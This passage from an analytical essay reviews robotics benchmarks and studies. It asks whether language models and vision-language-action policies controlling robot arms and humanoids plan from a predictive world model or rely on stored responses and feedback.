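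Not knowing how to hold an object can have a similar effect. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report on the simulated benchmark RoboColiseum, describes a task where a two-armed robot had to lift a pot. A model recognized the pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The report concludes that such models lack physical common sense. But general-purpose models have certainly read that pots have handles, so this one may have known this and failed to apply it. If so, the failure is stronger evidence against Bruce G's assertion that the system uses its model than against the assertion that it has one.

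### Supervising a trained robot policy

In another set of trials, Berman and colleagues paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed, and could also give MolmoAct instructions.

Every language model did far better on the 40 tasks when it could accept or override MolmoAct's proposed movements than when it controlled the arm directly. This is little evidence of the language models' own ability, because one that accepted every proposal would have scored as well as MolmoAct alone. MolmoAct alone succeeded 86% of the time, according to Understanding Robots' newsletter article *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, and every language model lowered that success rate. Mythos Preview lowered it more than Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 did, because it often overrode movements that would have worked.

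The researchers then wrote three tasks with new goals in scenes from the benchmark. MolmoAct alone never completed any. Each language model made 36 attempts, 12 per task. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did slightly better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. The older Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, so they evidently didn't detect that the proposals had become bad. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer, though they usually couldn't find a better movement.

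These three tasks are the study's best evidence on variants. Since MolmoAct failed every time, the successes must have depended on something the language model contributed. But that contribution need not have been physical prediction. If MolmoAct has learned to put a bowl on the stove and the new goal is to put the bowl on a shelf, the language model could let MolmoAct pick up the bowl as usual and take over only for the last few movements. It would need to recognize which familiar task resembles the new one, but it could then rely largely on visual feedback to guide those movements. The samples are also small, so a model that succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

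### Memory and moves fixed in advance

To test whether models need a record of what they have done so far to plan a long sequence, Berman and colleagues deleted most of the earlier images and commands during the manipulation runs. They kept either the last six or the last twelve turns, along with the first ten, because models without the first turn stopped following basic conventions and went in circles. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse with the shortened record. Some weaker models improved, perhaps because the long record had confused them.

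The researchers concluded that the models adapt mainly to the last few steps. This is consistent with feedback control, but also with planning. After each move, a planner can use the current scene and the goal to make a new plan, and in these tasks the latest image shows nearly everything that matters. Deleting the record would be more informative in a task with a hidden object, where the latest image is not enough.

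Removing the whole record may do more harm. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the RoboColiseum trials, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had its history, but in only two without it. Four runs are too few to establish the difference. Both times it failed, it lifted the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it, which is more informative than the success counts. The models in the Anthropic study always kept at least the last six turns, and that record showed that their latest attempt hadn't worked.

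In the same trials, the researchers measured how much the models depended on correction. When they stopped telling the models how far each movement had deviated from the command, success on tasks that test instruction-following fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of decisions per run rose from 16.7 to 35.6. The success rate alone would not show this increase in trial and error.

The clearest test of planning in the Anthropic study was the open-loop hallway course for the four-legged robot. The model had to choose every command in advance, so feedback during the run can't explain a success. The models generally struggled without practice. They all improved after a few practice runs on the same course, and Mythos Preview did well after a single example.

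Practice may have taught a model how far the robot travels for a given command, which would improve its predictive model and help it on any course. Or the model may have adjusted one sequence until it worked. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even with twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues infer that the models learn a specific sequence and are not yet general planners.

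That inference is plausible, but small errors also accumulate on a long course. A better way to tell the two explanations apart would be to let the models practise on one short course and then test them on a different one of the same length. Unlike a memorized sequence, a corrected estimate of the robot's speed would carry over to the new course.

Two other navigation tasks suggest that correcting mistakes and replanning can develop separately. In one, the model had to notice from an image that a turn was incomplete and finish it. Opus 4.7 scored 24 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 on this task. In the other, invisible walls blocked the direct path to a visible goal, so the robot had to find a way round, sometimes by moving away from the goal. Here Opus 4.7 scored 3%, and Opus 4.6 scored 15%. An overall average would show little change between the two models, even though Opus 4.7 was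 better at correcting mistakes, which a feedback controller can do, and worse at replanning, which such a controller can't do.

### How close the study comes to the proposed test

The arm trials follow Bruce G's procedure in some respects and depart from it in others:

| | Bruce G's test | Arm trials by Berman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | One small move at a time, from a list in the instructions | One small move at a time, as seven numbers |
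| Feedback | New picture after each move | New images and force readings after each move |
| Setting | Real table and arm | Simulator |
| Tasks | Many private versions, very different from the training | 40 public tasks, plus three new goals in existing scenes |
| Human comparison | People type the same commands | None reported |

Using a public benchmark weakens the evidence less here than it would for a VLA. These were general-purpose models without special training for robots, so moving the arm was unfamiliar to them even if their training text included descriptions of LIBERO. Any familiarity would also tend to raise the scores, which were very low. The public benchmark would be a bigger problem if a later model scored 90%, because its developers could have trained it on the same tasks.

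The lack of a human comparison is more serious. People might also find it hard to steer a gripper by typing seven numbers at a time while looking at two-dimensional images. The models' 5.5% success rate would point to a cognitive gap if people succeeded in 90% of attempts, but would mostly reflect a bad interface if people succeeded in only 10%. Bruce G proposed human trials for this reason.

The study also tested a narrow range of new versions. The three new tasks changed only the goal, and the models attempted them with MolmoAct's help. No trial introduced a second arm, a new set of commands or an object with unexpected physical properties, so the results can't show how well the models would perform with those changes.

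### Comparisons with people

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) did include people using the same controls as the language models. The robot was a small wheeled machine with no arm that had to help deliver butter in a real building. It had commands to drive, turn, take photographs, view a map and send messages. Three people operated it through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. They completed 95% of the tasks on average, compared with 40% for the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

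The gap in physical reasoning was probably smaller than the gap in these averages, because two of the six tasks depended on paying attention to people. In one, the robot had to notice that someone had moved and ask where they were, and every model failed every time. In the other, it had to wait until someone confirmed that they had taken the butter, and even the human operators succeeded only 67% of the time. On a simpler task, finding packages near the entrance, three of the six models and the human operators succeeded in every run.

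One task tested planning more directly by limiting the robot to 4 metres per command, so the operator had to divide a long route to the kitchen into stages. The people always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five runs, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen and ignoring the walls. After repeated failures, the robot drifted around a corner and ended up within 4 metres of the kitchen. It could therefore complete a multi-step task without a multi-step plan, and this was clear only from a record of the chosen points.

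Speed can also mislead. In their successful runs, the language models were faster than the people on every task, partly because the researchers had designed the interface for the models. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at programming a robot dog to do a set of tasks. The people were Anthropic employees without expertise in robotics, and much of the work was writing software. Part of the difficulty was connecting to the robot, which an earlier Claude model and the human team without AI had both failed to do. Bruce G suggested time as one measure of performance, but a system that writes code quickly could finish first without being any better at predicting physical events.

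*CaP-X* compared robot programs written by language models with programs written by people. Seven of its authors, each with at least two years' experience programming robots, wrote programs for the seven main tasks, such as stacking cubes and passing an object between two arms. They used the same low-level commands as the models. None of the twelve models matched the human average success rate of 88.5% when given one attempt without feedback. The comparison was uneven, though, because the people tested and corrected their programs until they worked.

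The gap mostly closed when the researchers built a system that could revise its programs after each attempt, reuse functions from earlier successes and combine suggestions from several models. On four of the seven tasks, it did about as well as the human programs or better. This suggests that many of the earlier failures happened because the models had only one attempt. But the later successes are weaker evidence of accurate prediction, because the system could find out what worked by trying it.

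The models succeeded less often when they received a camera image after each attempt than when they received only the program's text output. Their success rose when another model described in words what had changed in the scene. The researchers suspect that models seldom learn to combine images of physical tasks with programming. As with the cursor, results for the same scene could differ greatly depending on how the model received the information.

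The study also tested its improved system on altered LIBERO tasks. In some, objects had swapped places. In others, the instruction named a different object, such as the frying pan instead of the coffee pot. Across three groups of tasks, the system succeeded in 12% to 26% of attempts after the swaps and 14% to 18% after the instruction changes. VLAs almost never succeeded after the instruction changes. A system that simply repeated a stored movement would fail in both cases, so these modest scores are evidence that the improved system was not doing that. They are weaker evidence of physical reasoning inside the language model, because even the low-level commands included software that found an object by name and calculated the joint movements.

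### Models released since July 2026

Direct control improved sharply with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, about two months after the Anthropic study. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, had models use a real robot to place a block in a bowl. According to Understanding Robots, Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 5% of attempts and Astra in 95%. Still, Robocurve's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes Fable 5 as sometimes better than the VLA MolmoAct2 on simple tasks.

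A success rate of 95% rules out most explanations based on luck, and a system without any state model could hardly achieve it. But feedback could be enough for this task, as it is for sorting cubes. Robocurve also tested a harder and more revealing version, in which a piece of paper covered the bowl. Claude Opus 5 still put the block inside, although it took seven minutes. A rule that only brings the block closer to the bowl would leave it on top of the paper. Claude had to deal with the paper too, either because it predicted the problem or because it saw the first attempt fail. It would help to know whether the arm moved the paper before it first tried to place the block.

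Astra's results also depend heavily on the controls. In another Robocurve experiment, the model had to stand three bottles upright using real arms. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls. New software then let the model adjust the speed of movements and send several commands in one response. With the same limit on calls to the model, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The model hadn't changed, so a lack of physical knowledge alone can't explain the earlier failures.

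Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested an interface with preset moves, which is closer to Bruce G's. Astra selected the right object in 90% of attempts when it steered a two-armed robot from camera images. It succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier task when it chose from a list of preset moves based on text descriptions. Bruce G's test has preset moves but also provides pictures. Toropov changed both the type of control and the type of input, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the difference. It does show that a low score on one interface can badly underestimate what a model can do. The low average that Zhang and colleagues measured for Astra may also underestimate its ability.

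The choice of tasks matters as much. RoboDojo, an academic benchmark, has 42 simulated tasks, and Astra briefly had the highest average score. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra excelled at tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that needed precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. If the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks, Astra might not have ranked first. As a test of Bruce G's claim, the number-tile task mainly shows whether a system can turn a written goal into a target arrangement. Once the system knows the right order, moving the tiles requires only basic manipulation.

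Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that used new scenes more systematically. Nine models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with changes to the room, lighting, layout and details such as the melody to play or the shelf to use.

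GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs, including every run on a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Because the scenes were new, the models probably weren't replaying exact movements from practice. But the kind of task stayed the same, so the test measures how well the models adapt to new layouts and details more than how well they adapt to "very different" versions.

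Some household tasks were too hard for all of the models. In 90 dishwasher runs, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. Grasping seems to have been a large part of the problem. Laurente-Ticong notes that in every successful run with a box, the robot pressed it between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it, which works for a box but not for a plate or a sock. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had been warned that it was fragile. A broken dish doesn't show whether the model failed to predict which movements would break it, or predicted this correctly but couldn't control the hand well enough.

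Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark from 28 November 2026, comes closer to separating these causes by running the same jobs with two kinds of body. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*, a Vietnamese news report, describes 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, laboratories and offices. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. With a full robot body, none of the nine models completed any.

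Fable 5.2 had completed five of the jobs with floating grippers, so it must have been able to work out what those jobs required. Its failures with the robot's body must come from the extra demands of controlling it, such as the limited reach of the arms. A missing predictive model could still explain these failures, because the robot's body is part of the physical world and a system has to predict how it will move. But the gap would be in the model of the body, and Fable 5.2 might still predict quite well what happens to the cups and drawers.

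The length of the jobs adds another difficulty. When the researchers tested short steps separately, each from a prepared starting position, Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 (about 58%). At that rate, five independent steps in a row would all succeed only about 6% of the time, even if the model always chose the right next step.

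## Trained robot policies on changed versions of their tasks

In the Anthropic trials, the VLA MolmoAct did well on familiar LIBERO tasks but never reached a new goal in the same scenes. Several research groups have looked for the cause of such drops in performance by changing one feature of a benchmark at a time. Their results show what VLAs tend to learn from demonstrations, and how limited a policy can be even when it scores high on a manipulation task.

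### What training on demonstrations rewards

Engineers usually start with a vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Each recording contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the motions that followed and a written instruction. The network learns to output an "action chunk", a short series of future motions. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give the usual training objective, which is to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

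log π(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t)

This formula expresses behaviour cloning. Here a_{t:t+H} stands for the recorded motions from time t to t + H, o_{t−T:t} for the recent observations, and C_t for the instruction and any other context.

The next camera image doesn't appear in this formula, so a network can do well without predicting the result of a motion. It can also do well without using the instruction. If every recording from one kitchen ends with the bowl on the stove, the network can learn to put the bowl on the stove whenever it receives an image of that kitchen.

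LIBERO makes this shortcut easy. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as its training tasks. Only the starting positions of the objects differ, and by amounts that are hard to see. A table with one stored sequence of motions for each of the 40 tasks might score very well, so a score above 90% is almost no evidence against the stored-response explanation.

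### Moving the objects, the camera and the arm

Zhou and colleagues tested three VLAs, running each changed task 50 times: OpenVLA, and π0 and π0.5 from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. All three do very well on the original LIBERO tasks. When the researchers moved the target object by more than 0.2 units on the benchmark's scale, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units. After these failures, the gripper was usually near where the object had been in training.

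In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the researchers took the bottle away, the arm still reached to the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

These failures count against feedback control as well as against a world model, because a controller that steers towards the target would have followed the bottle to its new position. An arm that reaches for a missing bottle isn't using even a simple state model of where the bottle is, so stored responses are the best explanation. Stored responses explain π0.5 less well, because on one group of tasks it succeeded in 38% of runs with changed positions, while the other two models never succeeded.

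*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change to their tasks. The table gives the success rates of four of the models, in per cent.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
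| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

A system that relies on stored responses could still succeed with a new background, as long as it ignores irrelevant parts of the image. Moving the camera is a more informative test because it changes where every object appears in the image without moving the objects themselves. A system that had worked out where the objects were relative to the arm could compensate, but one that had linked image positions directly to motions would reach for the wrong place. The large drops suggest that most of these models had learned the direct link.

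OpenVLA-OFT did better because it also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. A version without that camera succeeded in only 16.8% of runs after the main camera moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs, but they almost always failed when both cameras were blacked out. The wrist camera shows the gap between the gripper and the object wherever the main camera is, so these models probably use visual feedback for the last part of the movement.

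Newer policies are much less fragile. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average success rate of 87.8% on the LIBERO-Plus changes for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5. Its model, one of a family of policies that also learn to predict future video, succeeded in 96.2% of runs with a new starting pose. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects remained difficult. However, none of the seven changes gives the robot a different goal. Even the reworded instructions describe the same result, so a policy could succeed under all seven changes while ignoring the instruction.

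### Changing or removing the instruction

When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the robot still made almost the same motions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction altogether. The average success rate on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.

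Removing the instructions affected some groups of tasks much more than others, which the averages don't show. In one group, each task has its own set of objects, and OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.4% with instructions and 98.2% without. In another, ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. Its score there fell from 97.9% to 10.0%, which is what a robot would get by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. So the network uses the instruction where the training data made this necessary. Fei and colleagues also found no loss on the first group, but they found a large loss on long tasks, where Fang and colleagues measured 85% success without instructions.

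*LangForce* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, for which the researchers built the rival system. They trained one network with instructions and another with only images, then ran both on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. The network with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of runs and the one without in 44.6%. A single success is therefore only about 1.07 times as probable from the network given the goal as from the other. Bruce G's claim is about planning from a goal in text, and a benchmark where instructions make so little difference can hardly test it.

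Giving the robot a different, feasible instruction in a familiar scene is a much better test. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", and made similar changes to other tasks. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to pick up the original object. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 tasks of this kind and recorded how often each model did the new task and how often it did the old one instead:

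| Model | Did the new task | Did the old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

When the robots failed, they usually completed the wrong task, so poor control of the arm can't explain most of these failures. The results are consistent with the scene triggering a stored response. They are direct evidence against the claim that these systems use a model to plan from a written goal, at least in scenes where they have practised a different task.

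They are weaker evidence that the networks lack the necessary information. On 15 of the tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up, and the average success rate of the three models doubled from 20% to 40%. The practised response had evidently been suppressing motions that the models could sometimes produce. In a second experiment, the researchers computed the robot's motion twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerated the difference:

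motion = motion without instruction + ω × (motion with instruction − motion without instruction)

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence than usual, which raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8% with no further training. The rate rose to 21.7% when a separate network, trained only on images, supplied the motion without an instruction. π0.5 had not changed, so it must already have contained some information about the new goal that normally had too little effect on its behaviour.

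Zhou and colleagues also combined two familiar instructions. The model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told to do one and then the other. A system that plans from a written goal should find this easy if it can already do both parts. This failure is therefore stronger evidence against planning than failure on a task that also needs a new skill would be.

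### New homes and new robots

The VLAs in these studies received their final training on a small set of simulated scenes. Physical Intelligence has tried to prevent memorization by collecting data in many real places. *π0.5* (2025) reports tests of the π0.5 model in three real homes that were not in its training data. Mobile robots put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer. The developers chose the tasks and ran ten trials of each, scoring the share of steps the robot completed. The robots made consistent progress in all three homes.

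The trials tested only familiar kinds of task, though in new rooms with new furniture and objects. Ten trials are also few for a claim about reliability, because even ten complete successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%.

Physical Intelligence then varied the number of places in the final stage of training from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of different data samples the same. It tested the models in mock homes that were not part of that training. Performance generally improved with the number of places. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. At that point, an unfamiliar home was hardly more difficult than a familiar one, so success in it was weak evidence of anything beyond interpolation between homes.

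Ai and colleagues tested the company's later model, π0.7, on bigger changes. They used four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, with 14 scenarios that each contained three to six instructions. They also reversed familiar tasks. In training, robots had put rubbish in a bin and dirty dishes in a tub, but the test instruction was to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. π0.7 did this much better than the company's earlier models, so the instruction-swap failures are not inevitable for a VLA.

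A second reversal, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, succeeded only with help from a separate image generator, which Ai and colleagues call a lightweight world model. The generator produces a picture of how the scene should look after the next step, and the policy then moves the robot to make the scene match. This success therefore shows little about what the policy network has learned by itself.

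The most demanding comparison changed the robot. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding mostly with a small two-armed robot, and never with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. π0.7 folded shirts with the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had used the small robot extensively but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, succeeded in 80.6%. As Bruce G recommends, the people used the same equipment as the AI system. They had an average of 375 hours' experience of operating robots, which made them a tougher standard than his "typical people".

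Operators of the small robot had often tilted its gripper to pin the cloth against the table. With the larger arms, π0.7 approached the cloth from directly above, which suited their position. Replaying the recorded folding motions would not have produced this grip. But the training data did include other tasks with the UR5e arms, so the network might have combined the way those arms usually pick things up with the order of folds it had learned from the small robot. That would be useful generalization, but it needn't involve predicting how the cloth will move.

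### New tasks

π0.7 also did some short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as spinning a desk fan and pressing the plunger of a coffee maker. A longer task, cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, went less well. According to the company's announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the robot made several false starts after a plain instruction and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it with instructions for each step, such as "open the air fryer". The company then used the coaching sessions to train a second policy that issues the step-by-step instructions, and the robot could do the task without a person.

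When a person coaches the robot, the person has already worked out which steps lead to the goal and in what order, so the trial tests only whether the robot can carry out each step. The second policy has learned the order from the same coaching. Of the three conditions, only the plain instruction tests whether the robot can plan from a written goal, and the robot didn't finish the task in that condition.

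The company searched its data at length for the source of π0.7's ability to use an air fryer. It found two episodes in which a robot closes one, and some relevant recordings in DROID, a public collection of robot data. Ai and colleagues say that in a dataset this large, related skills may also appear under a different label or as an incidental part of another task, so they can't say for certain which tasks are unseen. Success rates are between 60% and 80% on tasks they believe are unseen or that pair a known task with a new robot, and often exceed 90% on familiar tasks.

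Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports average progress scores, which give credit for unfinished tasks and so aren't success rates. The model scored 0.83 on familiar tasks, 0.81 with visual changes, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 in tests of action generalization, which require different movements. Changes to the image alone lowered the score least and changes to the required motion lowered it most, which fits the perturbation studies. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid's whole body and adapt to a new robot in a few hours. If that adaptation includes practice on the new robot, the robot is no longer unfamiliar when the test begins.

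Generalist AI released the robot model GEN-1.5 in August 2026. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports average success of 59% on ten tasks the company chose, including opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. For each task, the model received one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and no further training. Ten small updates to the network, based on five minutes of demonstrations, raised the average to 83%.

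A demonstration helps the system much more than a written goal does, because it contains a sequence of actions that works. The robot still has to adjust that sequence to new positions and recover from mistakes, but it doesn't have to discover which actions will reach the goal. Most of the ten-task result is therefore better evidence of skilled imitation than of planning.

Some of Generalist AI's individual examples are more revealing. After five minutes of demonstrations in which people swept a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot received a dustpan instead and used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. In another, the robot removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl before putting the block inside, although no demonstration had included the paper. Repeating the demonstrated motion or following a simple rule for approaching the bowl would not have been enough.

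These runs would be good evidence of prediction if they were typical. Generalist AI presents them as examples, without saying how often the robot succeeded with a dustpan or how many other tools it tried, so Mayo's objection to selective reporting applies. The company did look for similar tasks among 1,891,392 training scenes and found nothing close, but it searched by language and could have missed a relevant action that nobody had described.

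### Tasks that outsiders choose

The developers of π0.5, π0.7 and GEN-1.5 chose the tasks for the tests above, so none of those tests meets Bruce G's secrecy condition. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose the tasks, using the same type of robot arm. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies from closely matched starting positions without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and says which did better.

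The first study covered seven policies and 612 paired comparisons. To check the method, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, making 4,284 runs. Rankings from the paired comparisons agreed better with the ranking from all the runs than did a conventional evaluation with a fixed set of 17 tasks and 44 runs per policy. A small set of tasks chosen by researchers can thus be misleading even about which of two policies is better, which is easier to tell than whether either has a world model.

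RoboArena comes fairly close to the secrecy that Bruce G wanted, because developers can't train for a scene that an evaluator has only just arranged. But the secrecy ends with the first run. The policies run on remote servers that their developers can host, and those servers receive the images and the instruction. The project also publishes its results. An evaluator who reused a task would therefore have to assume that developers knew about it.

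The evaluation method used by Atreya and colleagues is further from the required novelty. Evaluators can choose any task and don't compare it with the training data, so even a secret task may resemble what the policies were trained on. Atreya and colleagues expect evaluators to adapt their tasks to what current policies can do, which is sensible for ranking policies but tends to exclude the strangest variants. The method also makes it hard to change one condition at a time, and a ranking doesn't show whether the best policy is reliable. No people operated the arms for comparison.

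### Measuring how new a task is

Researchers can guarantee that a test is new in a specific way by dividing the possible tasks before training. *MESA* (2026) splits the usable part of a simulated table in two, with objects starting in one half during training and in the other during the spatial test. This is harder than an ordinary change of position because the new positions don't lie between the old ones, so a network that only blends nearby examples should reach towards the wrong half. A second test uses objects left out of training. The guarantee covers only the benchmark's own training data, and earlier training on other robots may already have taught a network to reach to both sides.

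Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, propose a method for existing datasets, called RADAR. It classifies a test task by comparing it with individual demonstrations:

- the task is in-distribution if some demonstration has a matching scene and its motions would work;
- it requires visual generalization if the scene is new but the motions from some demonstration would work;
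- it requires behavioural generalization if no demonstration contains motions that would work.

For the instruction "put the lemon on the plate", slightly different lighting still counts as in-distribution, adding objects to the table counts as a visual change, and moving the lemon counts as a behavioural change.

RADAR first uses the internal activity of a VLA to find the 20 to 50 recordings most similar to the test task, because comparing the task with a million recordings would take too long. A vision-language model then compares these recordings with the task. In experiments where the researchers knew the right answers, the best model classified 92.5% of pick-and-place tasks correctly. Its accuracy was 72.8% for unzipping a lunch bag and 55.2% for folding a dress, because it often missed small differences in position or shape.

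The behavioural category is also very broad. When Gao and colleagues compared 35 test tasks with a large public dataset, they found no demonstration with exactly the right motions for any of them. All 35 therefore counted as behavioural, but a lemon that is two inches from its old position and a task that needs a new tool are not equally hard for a system that interpolates. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RADAR doesn't estimate the size of the change. RADAR also requires access to the training data, so evaluators usually can't measure a task's novelty while keeping the task secret from the system's developers.

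### Does broad training make everything interpolation?

Zhou and colleagues attribute high LIBERO scores to interpolation within a narrow range of training examples, which is convincing when the test tasks differ from the training tasks by barely visible shifts. The same argument can extend to much larger datasets. If a company has recorded enough homes, objects and tasks, almost any test will resemble some combination of them, and success will never require a world model. Ai and colleagues accept that π0.7 may succeed mainly by "remixing" skills from other situations, but they regard this as the essence of compositional generalization and say that the practical benefits are the same either way. That is a good answer for someone who wants a useful robot, but it doesn't settle whether the robot has a world model.

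One reply is that interpolating successfully across enough variety may require a model. Suppose some demonstrations move a cup past the left side of a bottle and others move it past the right. The average of the two motions would hit the bottle. Blending motions from demonstrations that look similar can also fail, because a full glass and an empty one look much alike but need different handling. To choose useful demonstrations to blend, a network needs an internal measure of similarity that depends on physical facts, such as whether the glass contains water. The more varied the tasks, the more of these facts it has to take into account.

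Gao and colleagues measured how much a network's internal activity shifted when they changed a task, and their results give this reply some support. In VLAs, changes that required new motions generally had a larger effect than changes to only the scene's appearance. Networks trained on images and text but not on robot data separated the two kinds of change less well. A VLA trained on a quarter of the usual robot data was also worse at finding demonstrations whose motions would still work. Training on more varied robot data therefore seems to produce internal activity that groups situations by what the robot should do in them.

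That still falls short of a predictive model. A network could separate full glasses from empty ones, and move the full ones slowly, without any information about what would happen if it moved them fast. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies a predictive model only for a system competent at a wide enough range of goals, and success rates of 60% to 80% on a handful of new household tasks don't establish such competence.

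Ai and colleagues also tested the effect of variety by training one version of π0.7 without the most diverse 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. The version without the most diverse data did much worse on new short tasks. Both views predict this result, because varied data gives an interpolating network examples closer to the new tasks and also makes any network more likely to learn general facts about objects.

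A test could separate the two views by combining familiar elements so that the right action differs from anything in the relevant demonstrations. For example, the training data might include full glasses only on level trays, and sloping trays only with solid blocks. In the test, a full glass stands on a level tray, and the only route to the goal is a ramp that will tilt the tray. A system that blends the old motions would carry the tray up the ramp as it did with the blocks and spill the water. A system that predicts the spill could first pour some of the water into an empty jug. Reacting to feedback wouldn't be enough, because spilled water can't be put back. The developers would still have to confirm that no recording in the training data shows a robot pouring out water before a climb.

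## Robots built with an explicit world model or planner

Engineers build a predictive model into some robots, so researchers don't have to infer that these robots have one. If a VLA poured out some water before carrying a glass up a ramp, researchers would have to infer that it had predicted the spill. Researchers can use robots with built-in models to test Bruce G's inference, by measuring how much more often these robots pass new variants than other robots do.

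A VLA may have learned its own world model, so its success on a task shows only that the task doesn't require a built-in one. A cleaner comparison uses two copies of the same system and removes the predictions from one of them.

### Imagining the task on video

1X (2026), the company that makes the humanoid robot NEO, describes a policy that starts from a video generator. It works in three steps:

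1. The video model receives an image from NEO's camera and a written instruction, and generates five seconds of video in which NEO does the task.
2. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, compares frames of this video and works out which motions would take the robot from one to the next.
3. NEO carries out those motions.

The video model first learned from web video. The company then trained it on 900 hours of people's first-person video and 70 hours of data from NEO. The second network learned from 400 hours of NEO's movements, including random ones.

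In the notation used earlier for policies and predictive models, this design splits the same probability in a different order:

p(o′, a | h, g) = p(o′ | h, g) × p(a | h, o′, g)

The video model supplies the first factor, a prediction of what the camera will show if the robot pursues goal g. It doesn't take an action as input, so it can't predict what would happen if NEO pushed harder or gripped lower. The system generates one video of the future and copies it, without comparing the results of different actions. This falls short of the planning that Bruce G's claim requires, although generating several videos and choosing the best comes closer.

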